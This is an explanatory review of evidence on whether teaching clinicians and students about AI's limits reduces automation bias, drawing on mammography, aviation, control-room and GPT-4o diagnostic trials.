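# Does teaching clinicians and medical students about AI's limits reduce automation bias? The evidence, including ChatGPT in medical education

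## What is automation bias, and how is it measured in medicine?

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than it deserves, leading to errors the person would otherwise have avoided. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among clinicians who used decision support software. Such software now marks suspicious areas on mammograms, points out polyps during a colonoscopy and suggests diagnoses from a patient's symptoms. It is often right, so doctors benefit from using it, but automation bias can lead them to accept its output when it is wrong.

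The usual remedy for automation bias is AI literacy training, which teaches doctors and students what AI systems can do, where they fail and how to check their output. Whether this training reduces the bias is disputed. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), an influential review that predates most of today's systems, concluded that the bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Comparing that conclusion with newer evidence requires some care about what counts as automation bias, because several common measures of it also count other things.

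Much of the newer evidence concerns large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM learns from a large body of text which words are likely to follow others, and it uses this to write an answer piece by piece. Further training makes the answers more accurate, but a false sentence can still read as fluently as a true one. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) raises the concern that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the answer warrants. Sánchez found no study that tested this directly.

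### Errors of commission and omission

A commission error means following automated advice that is wrong, as when a radiologist agrees with software that marks a harmless shadow as suspicious. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Automation bias concerns a person's decisions, while the related idea of complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. A complacent doctor can go a long time without an error if the system is usually right. Parasuraman and Manzey treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both, and found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention.

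The best-known medical demonstration of commission errors is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram appeared beside a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestion was right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

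Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made a case look more suspicious than it was.

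These numbers are startling, but they need some discounting. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that 12 errors in 40 cases is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient was affected. The researchers also acknowledged, as the trade news site Diagnostic Imaging reported, that they had no readings without the AI, so 80% can't be taken as what these radiologists would have scored alone. The correct suggestions may have raised their accuracy just as the wrong ones lowered it, in which case an unknown part of the 60-point gap comes from the AI helping them.

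*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), an eye-tracking study of omission errors, compared mammogram readings with and without AI. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, read the same 60 with a commercial tool that marked suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool missed and 14 false alarms. On the cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the tool and 39% with it.

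The eye-tracking data may help explain how this happened. On those missed cancers, the readers' gaze settled on fewer points per second with the tool (0.44) than without it (0.47). The researchers attributed the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). The difference in gaze was small, however, given the large difference in detection.

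Readers did better with the tool on the mammograms that it had wrongly marked. Their median specificity, the share of healthy cases that a reader correctly passes, rose from 21% to 39%. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked a false alarm unaided, but only two did when the tool displayed three prompts. Wrong prompts therefore do not always lead to commission errors, at least among experienced readers. However, both changes could also appear if readers had become less willing to recall women by the aided round, which always came second. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and 14 missed cancers, and used one vendor's software, which the readers had little experience of using. Still, it compared the same people on the same images with and without the tool, which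 the 2023 experiment could not do.

### Why agreement with wrong advice overstates the bias

A doctor who sees a wrong suggestion from software and gives the same wrong diagnosis might have made that mistake without the suggestion, since cases that software gets wrong are often hard for people too. The matching error alone therefore doesn't show automation bias.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a trial in which 13 family doctors in the Madrid region each held 20 spoken consultations with computer-simulated patients, drawn from a pool of 40 deliberately difficult cases. Each consultation was randomly assigned either to show the doctor live suggestions from an LLM-based assistant or to run the assistant in the background, hidden from the doctor.

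When the wrong suggestion was visible, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When it was hidden, their first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). Cusacovich and colleagues call this second figure "error concordance", because doctors cannot adopt advice they have not seen. The 57% is therefore not the rate at which doctors adopted wrong advice, since some may have made the same error without it. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the gap was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8). This difference was not statistically significant, and the interval includes both no effect and a very large one.

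A larger analysis also found that people often make the same mistakes as an AI without seeing its advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments. Four of the datasets came from medical diagnosis and the rest from tasks such as spotting deepfakes. The analysis covered cases where one person and the AI disagreed, and tested how a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, would break the tie. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time.

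Measures of individual susceptibility are open to the same doubt. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong for two of them. They classed physicians as "susceptible" if they gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong. By that definition, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the physicians in internal and emergency medicine were susceptible. But the physicians never read the X-rays without advice, so the susceptible group could include some who would have got both cases wrong anyway. Human experts wrote all the advice, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system and some as coming from a radiologist. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label, so at least part of what is called automation bias may be a more general tendency to follow advice.

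A stricter measure counts only the cases in which wrong advice overturned a right answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. An answer was right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer when shown a wrong AI estimate. Earlier studies in other specialties found rates between 6% and 11%.

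The seven per cent figure is not directly comparable with the mammography results because the percentages have different denominators. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all the AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and no such error could occur, whereas Dratsch and colleagues looked only at cases with wrong advice. Even the strict measure probably contains some noise, since experts who repeat a difficult estimate after two weeks will sometimes change their answer even without AI advice.

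When the answer is a number, as it is here, researchers can also calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first answer towards the adviser's:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate toward the advice they receive, from 0 for no movement to 1 for complete adoption. A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which the average was about 0.3, and a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI in which it was 0.54. A high weight is not necessarily a mistake, because moving halfway is generally sensible when the advice is independent of one's own estimate. The measure doesn't show whether people rely on advice in the right cases.

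### Scepticism and discrimination

Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. The same person can do both. Better discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, would reduce both errors, unlike trusting all advice more or less.

Berger and colleagues separated the two with signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. When the AI contradicted people's first answer, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Someone who could not tell good advice from bad would switch equally often in both cases. A standard index of discrimination, d′, is the difference between the two switching rates after converting each to a position on the normal curve. Here d′ is roughly 0.4, where 0 means no discrimination. With a d′ of 1, the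 same people could have accepted 34% of the right advice and only about 8% of the wrong advice.

People in these datasets were poor at telling good advice from bad, and they rejected most of the good advice that contradicted them. Underreliance was more common than overreliance, which fits poorly with the idea that teaching should mainly encourage distrust. Part of the difference from the mammography experiment may come from the procedure, because people who have already given an answer tend to stick to it. Gaube and colleagues instead presented their advice together with the X-ray.

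A short formula shows why the distinction matters for training. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right, a the doctor's accuracy on those cases, and w the doctor's accuracy on the rest. Then

overall accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·w

In an invented example, the AI is right in 90% of cases. Before training, doctors get 92% of cases right when the AI is right (a = 0.92) and 40% when it is wrong (w = 0.40). Their overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 86.8%. One course only makes doctors more sceptical. They resist wrong advice more often, so w rises to 0.60, but they also reject some right advice, so a falls to 0.85. Another course makes doctors better at telling right advice from wrong, which raises w to 0.60 and leaves a at 0.92. The table shows the results, including what they would be if the AI were right less often.

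| Invented example | a | w | Overall, p = 0.9 | Overall, p = 0.7 | Overall, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.92 | 0.40 | 86.8% | 76.4% | 66.0% |
| Training adds only scepticism | 0.85 | 0.60 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| Training improves discrimination | 0.92 | 0.60 | 88.8% | 82.4% | 76.0% |

The sceptical course cut doctors' errors on wrong advice by a third, but with an AI that is right nine times in ten, their overall accuracy is 4.3 percentage points lower than that of doctors who took no course. Their accuracy is 0.20 higher on cases where the AI is wrong and 0.07 lower on cases where it is right. If p is the proportion of cases where the AI is right, the course improves overall accuracy only when 0.20 × (1 − p) is greater than 0.07 × p, which means p below about 0.74.

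That threshold belongs to the invented numbers, but the problem behind it is real. Experiments on automation bias need plenty of wrong advice, or there would be nothing to measure. The AI was right in 70% of the main set of cases in the 2023 mammography experiment, in 53% of those in the eye-tracking study and in 64% of the consultations where the Madrid doctors could see it. In test sets like these, a course that taught nothing but distrust could raise overall accuracy and look like a success. The same course could then do harm in a hospital whose software is right far more often. (The formula also treats all errors as equal, and a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary recall. A hospital might reasonably accept a lower total to avoid more of the former.)

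The published counts from the Madrid trial allow a rough version of this calculation with real doctors, assuming that a first diagnosis matching a correct suggestion was itself correct. When the assistant was right, the doctors' first diagnosis was correct in 47 of 73 consultations without the suggestions on screen (64%) and in 73 of 89 with them (82%). When it was wrong, they were correct in 14 of 47 without the suggestions (30%) and in 6 of 51 with them (12%). Visible suggestions were therefore associated with a rise in a and a fall in w of about the same size. Overall accuracy still rose from 51% to 56% because the assistant was right more often than not, but the difference was not statistically significant. The counts are small and unadjusted, but doctors who saw the suggestions seem to have agreed with the assistant more often in general, with little sign that they could tell when they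 should.

### What a fair test of training needs

To find out whether training affects automation bias, researchers need to compare trained people with an untrained group, preferably with random assignment. Without that comparison, they can learn that trained doctors still make errors, but not whether untrained doctors would have made more. Sánchez makes this point about a trial of doctors trained in AI in Pakistan, which neither estimated the effect of training nor showed that training fails. Testing one group before and after a course is better than nothing, but people may improve on the second test because they have had practice or because its cases are easier.

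The test also has to include both right and wrong advice, because if all the advice were wrong, a doctor who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Reporting a and w separately would let a hospital use its own value of p instead of the mix of cases the researchers chose. It also helps to give some participants right advice and others wrong advice on the same case, as Gaube and colleagues did with their X-rays, so that the difficulty of a case isn't mistaken for an effect of the advice.

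Researchers also need to measure how accurate doctors are without AI. They can ask for an answer before showing the advice, which lets them count how often wrong advice overturns a right answer, but people may stick to an answer once they have given it. Setting some cases with no AI at all avoids that problem but takes more cases and more of the doctors' time. Either measure helps researchers avoid misjudging the course's effect. If the trained group also does better without AI, the course may have improved their medical skills, or just their patience with difficult cases, without changing how they handle advice.

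## What did aviation and control-room experiments find about training?

Some of the oldest comparisons of this kind come from flight simulators and simulated control rooms. Psychologists in Illinois around 2000, and in Berlin from 2006 to 2012, gave volunteers an automated aid that was usually right but was made to fail a few times. Beforehand, they told some volunteers to check the aid, taught others about automation bias, and let others see the aid fail during practice. These types of training differed in how well they worked and in which errors they reduced.

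### Instructions to check, and lessons about the bias

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes experiments that a University of Illinois group ran with Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA's Ames centre. Students at a simple flight simulator used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge moved into its red zone. An automated aid announced most of these events and displayed an instruction for each. The researchers told the students that the aid was not completely reliable but the gauges and the map always were.

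The first experiment measured automation bias. Half of the 80 students had the aid, and each student dealt with 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Both groups faced identical events, so the difference is a fairly good estimate of how many omission errors the aid caused. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen each time. They still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84 for students without the aid.

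These students knew that the aid made mistakes. On average they thought 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%. Yet more than half of them followed at least four of the six wrong instructions.

The second experiment tested training on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. It included pairs because earlier experiments had mostly studied people working alone, as Mosier notes in *Aircrews and automation bias* (2001). The researchers told every student that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions. They told one group that they could check its instructions against the gauges and the map, and another group that they had to check every instruction. The remaining students also had to check every instruction, but the researchers additionally explained to them that people tend to over-rely on automated aids, described omission and commission errors,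 and said how to avoid them.

Students who were told only that they could check followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions (64%). The average was 3.31 (55%) for those told that they must check and 2.59 (43%) for those who were also taught about the bias. The lesson and the order to check together cut these commission errors by about a third. The order made no reliable difference by itself, and neither did a second crew member or the word "Verify" displayed with each instruction.

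It is less certain how much of the benefit came from the lesson. Skitka reported that the students who took it did significantly better than both other groups. If each group contained 32 individuals or pairs, the published averages and standard deviations imply that those students made 1.25 fewer errors than the "could check" group (95% confidence interval roughly 0.4 to 2.1) and 0.72 fewer than the "must check" group (roughly −0.2 to 1.7). Only the second comparison isolates the lesson, because both groups were given the same order to check, and on this rough calculation chance could explain that difference.

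None of the training affected omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, whatever their instructions. The journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), also reports that training about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This may be because a wrong instruction appears on the screen, which gives students a moment to remember the training, whereas they can catch an unannounced event only by watching the gauges constantly while also steering.

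The participants were students with a few minutes of practice. Skitka mentions a parallel NASA simulation in which the bias persisted among pilots, but they all worked in pairs, so there were no solo pilots for comparison.

### Letting trainees see the aid fail

A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied whether people learn more from a failure than from a warning. Volunteers supervised the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. When something broke, such as a valve, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended what to do. Volunteers could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for only ten seconds. The researchers had worked out which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis, so they could use the clicks to measure how thoroughly people checked, separately from whether they made an error.

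In the group's first work of this kind, published in 2006 and 2008, some of the 24 participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during practice, while others were only told that it might fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a 2008 follow-up by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports that those who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. However, they did not inspect the system more closely when there was no alarm, which is when a person has to catch faults the aid has missed.

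The evidence on errors was thinner. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 21% of participants, or about five out of 24, followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. They had generally checked less than the others, which supports the idea that complacency leads to commission errors, but five errors are too few to estimate reliably how many the training prevented.

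In a follow-up, Bahner and colleagues tested practice with missed alarms instead of wrong diagnoses. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. They told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During practice, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students and missed two of ten faults for the rest. The experimenter gave feedback to make sure the second group knew about the misses. In the test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

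At the first missed alarm, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures made an omission error, against 18% of those who had experienced them (seemingly eight people out of ten and two out of eleven). The students who had experienced failures had also been checking the system more often while it seemed to be working, with 19 clicks a minute against 14. By the second missed alarm, the gap in errors had almost closed, at 22% against 18%. The warned students had apparently learned from one missed alarm in the test what the others had learned during practice, but in a hospital that first miss could harm a patient.

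When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, however, 74% of the students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. All of them had already experienced at least two missed alarms, but this had not made them doubt the aid's diagnoses. Students in both groups had been opening only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues see some sense in this, because every earlier diagnosis had been correct and people should trust a function that has not failed more than one that has. For course design, though, the result suggests that people learn about the particular failure they experience without becoming more careful in general.

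### A first failure and a second

Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment in which automation bias persisted despite an explicit warning. Of 56 engineering students, 42 used one of three versions of a diagnostic aid, and the researchers warned all 42 to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students (43%) accepted it. Only one of the 14 students who worked without the aid misdiagnosed the same fault, so the fault's difficulty alone doesn't explain the errors. Because every student with the aid was warned, the experiment can't show whether the warning helped.

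Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had followed the instruction to check and had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. The students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who accepted it went through the readings at their normal pace.

The group's largest experiment compared people's responses to the aid's first and second wrong diagnoses. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, first reported it in 2010. The 2012 article covers the same 88 students, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups. For half of the students, the aid began the session with a wrong diagnosis. It then gave everyone either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Again, all the students had heard that the aid was imperfect and that they should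 always check it.

Nine of the 44 students (20%) who had not seen the aid fail before accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 (4.5%) who had seen one earlier failure. The difference was statistically significant. Accepting a wrong diagnosis is a commission error, and experience with missed alarms had not reduced commission errors in the 2008 experiment. The two results would be consistent if experience protects people mainly against the kind of failure they have seen, since the earlier and final failures here were both wrong diagnoses.

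The benefit came almost entirely from the shorter sessions. In those, after five correct diagnoses, six of 22 students accepted the first wrong diagnosis and none accepted the second. In the longer sessions, after 20 correct diagnoses, three of 22 accepted the first and two accepted the second. These numbers are too small to establish whether the protection lasts.

The click records are more encouraging. During the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and did not take significantly longer. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure and then slowly recovered, but they kept checking almost everything.

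Reichenbach and colleagues also stopped the simulation after the final decision and asked the students what they had seen. Of the 11 who had accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped at least one reading they needed. The other five had opened all the readings they needed, but four of them could not correctly recall what the readings showed. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal when it was much lower. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". So even if a course gets people to check the readings, some could still make the same errors.

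### Does "not prevented" mean "not reduced"?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These experiments are directly relevant to that conclusion. The table shows what each form of training added for people who already knew that the aid could fail.

| What the training added | Commission errors | Omission errors |
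|---|---|---|
| An order to check (Skitka) | 55% of wrong instructions followed, against 64% with permission to check; no reliable difference | No effect |
| The order to check plus a lesson about the bias (Skitka) | 43%, against 64% | No effect |
| Missed alarms during practice (Bahner and colleagues) | No difference; 74% of all students accepted the wrong diagnosis | 18% of students, against 80%, at the first missed alarm; 18% against 22% at the second |
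| One earlier wrong diagnosis (Reichenbach and colleagues) | 4.5% of students, against 20% | Not tested |

The review's conclusion holds if "prevented" means eliminated, since some people kept making errors after every form of training. But that doesn't mean training makes no difference. The lesson about bias, combined with an order to check, reduced commission errors, and experiencing a failure reduced errors of the same kind, at least for a while. A hospital would welcome a course that cut errors by a third, even if it didn't eliminate them.

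Manzey seems to have thought training had some use. In 2012, he and his colleagues cited the 2010 review when they suggested that operators' training should take account of the value of experiencing failures. The review also attributes automation bias to the person, the situation and the automated system together. On that view, training changes only one of several causes and would probably not remove the bias completely.

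A larger gap is that none of the experiments had a truly untrained comparison group. Every group with an aid heard that it could fail, which is the core of many AI literacy courses. The results therefore show how much bias remained after such a warning, and sometimes what a lesson or an experience added to the warning, but not what effect the warning itself had. In the flight simulator, students who heard no warning might have followed more of the wrong instructions, say 90%, or the same 64%.

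A later experiment, *Check the box!*, comes closer to isolating the effect of the warning, although it concerned software that helps employers choose between job applicants. Some participants were given only general information about the software, others were told about its errors, and others were reminded of their own responsibility. Learning about errors led people to check more, while the reminder did not. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this is only a correlation, and careful people may do both. The Berlin results are another reason not to treat checking as proof of fewer errors.

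### What carries over to medicine

These errors also occur in medicine. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed drugs on a simulated system with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. Compared with no alerts, correct ones reduced omission errors by 38% to 47%, depending on task difficulty and whether students were interrupted. Incorrect alerts increased omission errors by 25% to 33%. Students made commission errors, in which they accepted a false alert, at rates of 52% to 66%. The study did not test training, so it supports only the idea that doctors in training are open to the same errors as the students in the flight simulator.

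The older experiments used more reliable aids than much of the medical work, which made them more realistic in that respect. The flight aid gave a wrong instruction for only six events in 100, and the Berlin aid gave up to 20 correct diagnoses before its last, wrong one, whereas the simulated AI in the 2023 mammography experiment was wrong far more often. People had time to get used to a reliable system, as doctors do with good software. But the Berlin sessions lasted only hours, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that automation bias usually develops over months or years in real work. Their volunteers were also students in a laboratory, where mistakes had no serious consequences.

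A more serious difference is that anyone who checked properly in these experiments could find out whether the aid was wrong. The students in the flight simulator had gauges that were always right, and the volunteers in Berlin usually had to open two to four readings to confirm a diagnosis. A more suspicious student therefore lost a little time but had no reason to reject good advice. A radiologist who doubts an AI's mark on a mammogram has no such gauge and must look again at the same ambiguous image. The older tasks hardly tested whether people could tell good advice from bad when the evidence was ambiguous. Skitka's comparison of training groups covered only omission and commission errors, so it does not show whether the lesson also made students ignore correct instructions.

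Participants also got much better feedback than clinicians usually do. In the Berlin simulation, the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair, so participants discovered the mistake within minutes. This may largely explain why a single failure taught them so much. A doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion may learn of the mistake months later or never, for example if the patient goes to another hospital. Teachers could supply this feedback by planting known errors in training, but only for the kinds of error they think to include.

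Training that covers the right kinds of error is especially difficult to design for LLMs. Because the effect of experience was so specific, Bahner and colleagues advised that training should include failures of every function of an automated system. Their aid had two main functions, raising alarms and diagnosing faults, and each could fail in an obvious way. An LLM that answers clinical questions might invent a drug interaction, overlook a diagnosis, or give standard advice that is wrong for a patient because of something in their notes. No course could show students every such failure. The Berlin experiments give no reason to assume that people generalise more easily between errors in written answers than between missed alarms and wrong diagnoses, although they might.

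## Do doctors trained in AI literacy still follow wrong advice?

Doctors trained in AI literacy still follow wrong advice from ChatGPT, at least some of the time. The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan. The group posted *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* as a preprint in 2025, and NEJM AI published it in April 2026. The participants were qualified doctors who had taken a 20-hour course, whereas the students in Skitka's flight simulator had only brief instructions. But because every doctor in the trial had taken the course, the results can't show whether it helped.

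### The trial with planted errors

The 44 doctors came from several medical institutions in Pakistan. Their course covered what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The trial's registration, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, set a lower minimum of 10 hours, which had to include hands-on practice in prompting and evaluation.

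Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. For each one, they could consult a recommendation from GPT-4o, a model then available in ChatGPT, or rely on conventional resources instead. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive unmodified recommendations and another 22 to receive recommendations with errors planted in three of the six. According to MedPath, they meant the errors to be subtle and clinically significant, but noticeable to a trained doctor. They also randomized the vignettes' order so that nobody could guess the pattern.

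About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary of the trial in NEJM Clinician. The rest had the same training and could have consulted it, but did not.

For every vignette, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which recommendations each doctor had received.

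Doctors who received error-free advice averaged 84.9% on this diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 73.3% for doctors whose advice contained the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the most likely diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even in a trial of 44 people.

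The standard deviations for the most likely diagnosis are almost as large as they could be, which happens when nearly every answer is either completely right or completely wrong. The averages are therefore close to the share of cases the doctors diagnosed correctly, which was about nine in ten with error-free advice and about three in four with the planted errors.

The gap in the reasoning score is harder to interpret because its size depends on how the graders weighted the parts. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the plan the group registered before the trial, gave 2 points for the best answer on the most likely diagnosis. MedPath's copy of the other registration, which lists the trial as completed, gives 18 points for the same answer. If the graders scored one supporting and one opposing finding for each possible diagnosis, the most likely diagnosis went from about a tenth of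 the total score to 60%. On that assumption, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points would still have been roughly 8 points under the earlier plan. The result for the most likely diagnosis doesn't depend on these weights.

### How much each wrong recommendation cost

The averages cover all six cases, and in three of them the two groups received equally good advice. They therefore probably understate what happened when the advice was wrong. Because half of the cases were altered,

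average loss = (loss on altered cases + loss on unaltered cases) ÷ 2

If the planted errors made no difference to the unaltered cases, the loss on the altered ones was twice the average.

| Measure | Adjusted loss over all six cases | Implied loss on the three altered cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) | 28.0 points (16.6 to 39.4) |
| Most likely diagnosis | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) | 36.6 points (20.0 to 53.2) |

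The 28-point estimate for the loss in reasoning score on the altered cases assumes that the planted errors didn't affect scores on the unaltered ones. They could have affected those scores in either direction. A doctor who catches one planted error might start to reject correct recommendations too. If this lowered scores on the unaltered cases by 5 points, the loss on the altered ones would be 23 points. Catching an error might instead make a doctor more careful throughout. If that raised scores on the unaltered cases by 5 points, the loss on the altered ones would be 33 points.

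Results for each case would show whether the damage was concentrated in certain cases, but the abstract gives only averages across all six. Reasoning scores varied more among doctors who received planted errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, against 19.7), which indirectly suggests that it was. However, the spread would also widen if the errors misled some doctors badly and others hardly at all.

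The average loss of 28 points on the altered cases includes the 30% of doctors who did not consult ChatGPT. The planted errors could hardly have misled them, so the doctors who did consult it must have lost more than the average. If those who did not consult it lost nothing, those who did lost about 40 points (28 ÷ 0.7). This estimate is rough because a doctor may have consulted ChatGPT on some cases and not others.

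As in the 2023 mammography experiment, no group worked without AI, so these losses combine any harm from wrong advice with the absence of help from right advice. A more reliable system would also reduce their effect on overall accuracy. If an AI were wrong in one case in ten, a 28-point loss on those cases would lower the overall average by 2.8 points, although the patients in those cases would bear the full loss.

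### Why the result doesn't show that training fails

The doctors in this trial were still susceptible to wrong advice after twenty hours of training that explicitly covered evaluating AI output. This suggests that a course certificate alone does not give a hospital sufficient protection.

The trial's results don't establish whether the course helped, because they are equally compatible with a benefit, no effect and harm. If similar doctors without the course would have lost 45 points on the altered cases, the course cut the loss by more than a third, to 28. If they would have lost 28 points, the course made no difference, and if they would have lost 20, it made the loss worse.

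AI literacy training could plausibly make people more willing to accept an LLM's answers, because courses usually also teach how to get useful answers from one. In *Empowering nursing students during AI era*, for example, average acceptance of AI rose from 67 to 122 on a 136-point scale after a ten-session course. That study had no untrained group either, and it did not test whether the nursing students followed wrong advice.

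The trial did not measure how untrained doctors would have performed, so it cannot show whether AI literacy training reduces automation bias. Ashoo (2026) nevertheless wrote in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that the training "made no difference in automation bias". The newsletter AI-Rx went further: "This isn't an education problem. It's a neurobiology problem." AI-Rx also attributed the 14-point loss to "AI exposure", but both groups had access to AI and differed only in whether its advice contained planted errors.

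Later in the same article, Ashoo concluded more cautiously that no one can assume education alone will reliably protect against AI errors. The trial does support that conclusion. Sánchez likewise classed the finding as a "signal", a label for results from single studies or from designs that lack a necessary comparison.

AI-Rx recommended changing the software instead, such as by hiding the AI's recommendation until doctors have recorded their own reasoning. This may be good advice, but the trial doesn't show that it works better than training, because it varied neither the software nor the training. Qazi's group later found, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, that showing ratings and cues with the recommendations improved doctors' scores. Those doctors had all received AI training too, so the cues may supplement training rather than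 replace it.

### Trained doctors with unaltered advice

The same group ran a companion trial shortly before, between December 2024 and May 2025, to test whether trained doctors diagnose better with an LLM than without one. The preprint, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, reports that 60 doctors took part and 58 completed the study. LUMS's account of the paper published in Nature Health in 2026 gives the number as 58, which excludes the two who did not finish.

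All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training, which, according to LUMS, covered how to recognise the AI's mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work through up to six vignettes in 75 minutes, with either conventional resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4o, and did not plant any errors.

Doctors with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% on the diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 42.6% for doctors without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took roughly ten minutes per case. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

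These doctors outscored the model in 31% of cases, and Qazi told LUMS that those cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seemed to have missed. Some of the 31% is probably luck, since doctors' scores vary. Still, it is a hint that trained doctors could sometimes tell when the model had fallen short, which can't be seen in the planted-error trial's averages.

The benefit looks even more striking beside an earlier American trial. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 doctors through three academic medical centres in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4, an older model than GPT-4o, and the rest only conventional resources such as reference sites and Google. The doctors did not have to take a course first, and 14 of the 50 had used an LLM at most once.

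The doctors' median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8) is compatible with a modest benefit or a small harm. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that training doctors to write better prompts might help them get more from the model.

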